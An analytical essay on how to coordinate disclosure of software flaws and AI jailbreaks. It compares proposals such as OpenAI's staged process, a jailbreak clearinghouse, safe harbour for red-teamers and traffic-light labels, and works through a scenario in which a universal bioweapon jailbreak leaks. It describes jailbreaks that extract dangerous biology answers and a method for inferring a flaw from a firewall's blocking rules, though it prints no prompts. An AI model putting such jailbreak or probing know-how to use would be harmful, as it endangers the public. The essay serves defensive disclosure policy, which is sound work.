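The core group working on PHP2Shell included competitors too. Wiz co-founder Tomer Schwartz said they had worked without contracts and relied on trust, UA.News reported. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016) treats trust as one of the factors that determine what sharing information costs a company. Trust seems to have been enough for 15 people who talked almost every day for weeks and could expect to need each other again. But it could not prevent Calif from posting a video by mistake or restrain a consultant who had heard that there was no embargo.

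When Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak, it risked annoying Anthropic by speaking up, but it might have lost goodwill in Washington if it had kept quiet. A few weeks later, Anthropic was developing its jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, so there was no visible penalty for speaking up.

Fear of liability mostly encourages companies to say too little. Here, g is what a company gains by keeping quiet, such as avoiding legal costs and bad publicity, and v is the value of the information that others would stop sharing with it. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models this kind of defection. Companies in the model benefit when everyone shares security information, but each has a reason to withhold its own because disclosure can lower its market value and damage its reputation.

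Naghizadeh and Liu found that repeated dealings can solve this problem if future cooperation depends on past behaviour. Participants can use a rating system to see who has been sharing. If nobody can monitor them, they can get a similar result by telling each other whether they believe the others are keeping to the agreement.

Neither method appears to have been in effect after the Irregular incidents, when Google stayed silent until a newspaper asked. If a company puts its chance of being found out at 10 per cent, the $450,000 limit in the earlier example falls to $45,000, and one lawsuit could easily cost more than that. There is no evidence that Google stayed quiet to avoid liability, but a company that feared being sued would have had little reason to speak.

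The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement could have the same problem, because the other five members can't tell whether a member has found no jailbreak or is keeping one secret.

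## Designs that limit the damage when someone defects

Members of a sharing agreement often can't tell whether another member is withholding information, and a maintainer with 50 recipients can't know which will be careless. Since 2024, researchers and companies have proposed arrangements that would still do some good after a participant lets the others down. Some would create a new body to receive reports, and others are single rules a maintainer could adopt immediately.

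### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI announced its proposal on 21 October 2026, the day PHP released its fix. The proposal covers critical flaws that affect many products at once. Help Net Security describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
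2. Organisations that need a head start get one. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, while a security company writes rules that block attacks.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the date are firm, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes advice and helps operators install the fix.

Whether an organisation hears early depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment, and the maintainers make the final decision.

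Each recipient would get only the information its job requires. A company writing blocking rules might need a working attack to test them, but an official deciding whether to alert hospitals needs little more than the flaw's severity and the date. If the official's copy leaked, attackers would learn that a serious flaw existed but not how to exploit it. OpenAI admits that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability, as PHP's workarounds could have.

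The group would reconsider the release date if attackers started using the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch revealed it, or if slow repairs were putting users at greater risk. An agreement only to reconsider leaves a lot to argue about in an emergency, so participants could agree beforehand to move the release to the next day if the flaw's existence becomes known, and to release whatever is ready if a working attack leaks.

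The provision about slow repairs might have helped PHP most, since the memory problem went unfixed for two years. But OpenAI's process starts only once a flaw is confirmed as critical, and for most of that time nobody knew how serious this one was. PHP's own reform deals with this more directly. As well as ending the need for unanimity, the PHP Foundation plans to involve its leadership earlier in difficult cases, Root.cz reported.

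OpenAI's process has no central organisation or common budget, and nobody has to take part. Maintainers would be in charge, but PHP's maintainers were already short-staffed. Outsiders can help with repairs. According to 24-ore's *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit*, which relays a CyberScoop report, OpenAI says its Patch the Planet programme has developed and tested 661 patches, and maintainers have accepted 458 of them (69 per cent). Those figures don't show how many patches fixed serious flaws.

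### The consultation

OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long embargoes should last, how to balance early warning against the risk of leaks, and how to fix software that no longer gets updates. No formal responses appear to be public. 24-ore reported that Michael Aiello, who leads OpenAI's cybersecurity work, conceded that the PHP process did not go perfectly and that the organisations were learning as they went.

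In an interview in Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), former White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel said a demonstration attack used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach criminals' ready-made toolkits. He said this now takes hours or days. That is a good reason for keeping the last stages of coordinated disclosure short, since many people know about the flaw by then and patches are circulating. It matters less for how long a few developers can spend quietly building the fix.

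Daniel also said that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of vulnerabilities, and he saw no sign of that share rising. Five stages of coordination would therefore be wasted on most flaws, but it is hard to recognise in time the few that need it.

OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should exploit a flaw to repair machines that they own or manage but can no longer log into. This could repair a forgotten server, but someone would have to build a reliable attack and keep it from leaking. OpenAI has also described a possible future in which constant scanning of the whole internet either alerts website owners or patches their systems automatically. Alerts would be useful, but automatic repairs would need the owners' permission, and a faulty one could break thousands of websites at once.

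### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

OpenAI's process assumes that the finder can reach the maintainer, but many jailbreak researchers can't reach anyone at an AI company who can help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year. It would check who submitted each report, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and bring in outside specialists to judge whether the model's answers were actually dangerous.

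The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with an end date. A developer could no longer suppress a report by ignoring an email, because its competitors and the government would also have it. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would pay the finder a bounty, help them publish with credit, and release figures on how quickly each developer fixed its models.

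Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name an organisation to run the clearinghouse. Participating developers would fund the bounties, and joining would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its grades could leave and stop paying. Public funding, or a fee that developers had to pay regardless of their grades, would make the clearinghouse more independent.

A small part of this already exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's ordinary coordination process, so researchers don't have to wait for a new institution, and CERT/CC has already handled cases with many affected companies. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage. An email from CERT/CC is harder to ignore than one from a stranger,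 though CERT/CC can't force a developer such as xAI to change its model.

### Safe harbour

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI that covers more than jailbreaks. Researchers would follow set rules while testing and report flaws on a standard form. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

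They also want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test and report in good faith. In an earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others also asked developers not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Losing an account can be a more immediate threat than a lawsuit to someone who tests models for a living.

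Safe harbour should reduce the number of people who stay silent, or post anonymously, because they fear the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning of what happens when companies overdo legal threats or break promises made in good faith. One angry researcher is weak evidence, but a written promise of safe harbour is easy for a developer to make.

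Researchers are hard to tell from attackers, since both may ask a model how to culture a pathogen. To show the difference, researchers could register before testing, or agree to stop as soon as they have enough to prove the flaw. A developer's promise also binds only that developer, so someone testing models from five companies needs a promise from each, and none of these would prevent a government from prosecuting.

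### An early-warning system for dangerous capabilities

When a model has a dangerous capability that nobody can patch, the people who most need a warning may be hospital managers or vaccine makers. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues designed a process for warning them in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A coordinator would collect evidence from developers and other finders, through voluntary reports, compulsory ones or both, and pass the important findings to whoever could prepare a defence. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the US government to be the coordinator, presumably with public money.

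Nobody appears to have built this system as designed. CAISI sees only the models that developers choose to submit, and Gold Eagle handles software flaws. If an outside researcher found that a public model could help design a pathogen, no single office would be responsible for receiving the evidence and warning the right people.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Who would pay | Must developers take part? |
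|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five stages | Each project's maintainers, with partners | No common fund | No |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | An independent organisation, not yet chosen | Developers, for the bounties at least | No |
| FLARE-AI | University researchers, through CERT/CC | Not stated | No |
| Longpre and colleagues' reporting system | Developers, with shared infrastructure | No settled source | No |
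| Dual-use capability disclosure | A US government coordinator | Probably the government | Possibly |

### The risk of keeping everything in one place

A clearinghouse would be an attractive target. Suppose 40 unfixed jailbreaks are held in 40 separate places, each with a 1 per cent chance of a break-in over a year. The chance of losing at least one is 33 per cent, but the chance of losing them all is almost zero. If one clearinghouse with the same 1 per cent risk holds all 40, the chance of losing any falls to 1 per cent, but a break-in would expose all 40. The expected loss is 0.4 jailbreaks either way. In practice, the clearinghouse would also have to send copies to developers, so its risk would add to theirs.

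It could limit the damage by deleting full prompts once every affected developer had a fix, keeping only a hash to prove what it had received. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers, which means keeping old prompts. Those collections should be stored on a separate system from new reports. Some old prompts will still work on models whose developers never joined.

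### Staged notice and its critics

Telling people in stages is the best-supported of the individual rules. It worked for DNA screening, and under the survival formula it helps most when leaks are a bigger danger than rediscovery. However, people who are told late may have too little time to prepare. Semgrep had less than a day to prepare for Java4Shell, and the distributors got no useful warning of Dirty Frag. A maintainer should ask each recipient how much time it needs and give it roughly that much notice before the release.

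Smaller organisations have reason to distrust this. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) objects that when members pool findings under embargo, those who can pay are protected first, even though everyone uses the software. OpenAI's criteria would also tend to favour large companies, because they protect more customers and have staff who can handle secrets. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools for essential services with few security resources. That might help a small water company find flaws in its own systems, but not learn about flaws in PHP before the release.

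Warning large firms first can still protect small ones. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, security consultant Daniel Card pointed out that website owners on shared hosting had to wait for their provider to update PHP. Warning one hosting company could therefore protect thousands of small businesses. Early warning is harder to justify when a company sells early protection to its own customers and the public fix takes months.

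OpenUK suggests two measurements that would distinguish these cases: how long members have a hardened version before the fix reaches the public code, and what share of the findings ever reaches it. Neither figure is public. Maintainers could also publish the list of early recipients after each release, so that excluded organisations could see who was included and apply next time.

### Attaching the terms to every message

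The consultant who first posted about PHP2Shell said he had heard second-hand that there was no embargo. Every message about an embargoed flaw should therefore state when the embargo ends, whom the recipient may tell, and whom to call if the news gets out. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* recommends the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that security teams have used since 1999. Red restricts information to the people in the conversation. Amber allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with clients who need to know, green with the wider security community, and clear with anyone.

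The label doesn't include a date, so the sender has to add one. It is also voluntary and has no legal force. It would not have stopped Chainguard, which knew about the embargo, and people can drop it when they pass on news by phone. But it takes almost no effort to use, and it might have stopped the consultant, who was trying to be helpful.

### A release that is ready early

Meltdown and PHP2Shell both became public before their planned dates. A maintainer who has finished the fix, the advisory and the installation instructions several days early can respond by publishing them. PHP did this 23 hours after the first known post, and used much of that time to let distributors finish their packages.

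When a patch is finished early, more people have it while it is still secret. Outsiders can also spot the preparations. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont used public pre-release builds to work out which PHP version numbers would likely contain the fix. Version numbers don't help an attacker much, but an early build containing the fix would.

PHP also told users when the fix was coming, without describing the flaws. This gave administrators time to find their servers, but many took websites offline because they didn't know how bad the problem was. Australia's Signals Directorate took down cyber.gov.au, the site that carried its advice on the flaws. About three weeks later, ITPro found experts who thought the threat had been overblown, with millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

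The PHP team gave a more useful warning in November. Cybernews reported that the team announced a half-hour release window and said that exploiting the critical flaws required unusual settings. Most administrators could tell that they didn't need to switch anything off. The warning also gave attackers a small hint, but they had so little time before the release that it was probably worth giving.

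### Protecting users before the fix

A web security company can block attacks on its customers' sites before the owners install a patch. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* warns that this can reveal the flaw. An attacker can send many slightly different requests, see which ones a large network has started blocking, and work out what the new rule detects. The attacker can then try to exploit the flaw on sites without the rule.

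Fastly accuses another company of effectively disclosing the PHP flaws in this way. It doesn't name the company, but the description fits its competitor Cloudflare, which switched on protections about nine hours before the release. Amazon had seen attempted attacks about three hours earlier, so Cloudflare's rule can't have started them, though later attackers may have learned something from it. Once attacks had begun, leaving customers unprotected would have been hard to justify.

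Holding back protective measures makes more sense before a leak than after one. A company can write and test its rules without blocking anything, then switch them on once details are out or attacks begin. Maintainers can also recommend a broad precaution that doesn't point to the exact mistake. PHP's October advisory suggested turning off its upload-progress feature. Two days later PHP announced another flaw involving that feature, and anyone who had followed the earlier advice was already protected, according to PHP's *News Archive*. Broad precautions can disable something people use. The broadest one, disconnecting the website, reveals nothing about the flaw but causes much of the disruption an attack would.

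### Marked copies and suspension

A maintainer can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a confidential report, for example by changing the wording of a few sentences. Two versions of each of six sentences give 2⁶ = 64 different copies, enough for a list of 50 recipients. If somebody posts one, the maintainer can see whose copy it was.

Marked copies can identify a leaker only if the leaker copies the text. The first PHP post consisted of two identification numbers, a date and some claims about the flaws, and an AI model can reword a whole report in seconds. A mark also can't show whether the recipient leaked the report or someone stole it from them. None of the groups in these cases is known to have used marked copies, so their value is unproven. They seem most useful for a jailbreak, where the exact wording of the prompt may matter, but the maintainer would have to check that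 every version still worked.

Maintainers usually suspend anyone they know has broken an embargo. Suspension suits a company like Chainguard, which acted openly and needs future patches, but it does little about mistakes and can't be used against everyone. Calif had leaks in both the PHP and Java cases, but it had found the flaws itself, so removing it from a mailing list would not have kept it from knowing about them. Nor can anyone sensibly exclude an AI developer from reports about its own model.

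A milder penalty is to give the offender its next notice later and with less detail, as Microsoft did for some members of its programme. The offender's customers would still get some protection. The group should announce the penalties in advance, and be more lenient when a member honestly reports its own mistake than when somebody else discovers it. Otherwise, a company that has just posted the wrong video has a reason to delete it and say nothing.

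### Secrecy contracts with exceptions

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed exceptions for governments and other developers address the opposite problem, a finding that stays secret from people who need it. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme already allows reports to other developers, and no leak from such a report is publicly known. This is weak evidence because the programme is only a few months old.

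Each exception adds recipients who might leak the finding or overreact to it. When Amazon took the Fable 5 jailbreak to a cabinet secretary, a ban followed within a day. An exception for governments should name a technical body that can test the claim, without limiting any legal right to report it elsewhere.

The contract also needs an end date. OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls on all researchers to adopt a time limit and lets anyone copy its text. In a biology contract, the limit could apply only to publishing a general description.

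### No embargo at all

The Linux kernel's rule for AI-found bugs sets no embargo, so nobody can break one. It suits bugs that many people find at once and maintainers can fix quickly. During the oss-security debate, Lucas Holt asked people who go public to also use their AI to write a possible patch, and Stanley agreed. An overworked volunteer would still have to check the patch, but would at least have something to start from.

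Daniel's figure of 5 or 6 per cent may understate the risk of publishing unfixed flaws, because it comes from a period when maintainers handled many serious flaws privately. Attackers might exploit more of them if every report were public from the start. Repairing PHP2Shell in public would have left nearly every website using PHP exposed for ten weeks. A public jailbreak report that included the prompt would make it available to everyone.

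### A jailbreak that leaks on day 4

Suppose a clearinghouse exists and a researcher sends it a universal jailbreak that gets useful answers about biological weapons from models made by developers A, B and C. On day 0 the clearinghouse confirms the report and notifies all three, along with government testers, under a 14-day embargo. A expects to finish a new classifier on day 6, B on day 9 and C on day 13. These times are invented and may be optimistic, since Anthropic took up to 18 days to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak.

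On the morning of day 4, someone posts the full prompt on X.

| Time after the post | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | Clearinghouse | Checks that the prompt is genuine and alerts A, B, C and the government testers together |
| 2 hours | Developer A | Switches on its unfinished classifier, which also blocks some harmless requests |
| 3 hours | Clearinghouse | Asks X to remove the post and warns developers outside the original group |
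| 6 hours | Developer B | Blocks the prompt and close variants, and limits detailed biology answers to vetted users |
| 24 hours | Developer C | Has no working filter, so stops answering biology questions |
| After C has acted | Clearinghouse | Tells the public which models were affected and what protection is in place, without repeating the prompt |
| Next two days | All three developers | Search old conversations for the technique and report dangerous ones to the authorities |
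| Days 6, 9 and 13 of the embargo | A, B and C in turn | Replace the emergency measures with finished classifiers |
| From day 14 | Clearinghouse and researcher | Publish a general account, and try to establish whose copy leaked |

The clearinghouse alerts the developers before it tells the public because an announcement would send more people looking for the prompt. If the post is spreading quickly, the clearinghouse should confirm the leak sooner but not reveal that C is still unprotected. It can look for the leaker once the models are safer.

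Without the emergency measures, A's model would be exposed for two days, B's for five and C's for nine. The measures cut the longest exposure to 24 hours. C's delay matters most, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable model. A's two-hour response does little to protect the public while C's model is still exposed.

If the post had revealed only that a universal jailbreak existed, attackers would have learned little, and the developers could have kept their models running normally while they sped up work on the classifiers.

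Even this fairly successful response leaves several dangers. Anyone who got an answer in the first day still has it. A reworded prompt may get past the emergency filters, and the original prompt may work on a fourth developer's model. If one of the vulnerable models has open weights, people can keep using downloaded copies without any new safeguard. Meanwhile, a vaccine researcher who relies on C's model gets no answers about biology until day 13.

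The clearinghouse also cannot make C act. If C decides that losing its biology customers for nine days is worse than the risk, the clearinghouse can tell the government, which may not have clear legal authority to intervene either. The clearinghouse could also publicly name C as unprotected, but that would tell attackers which model to use.
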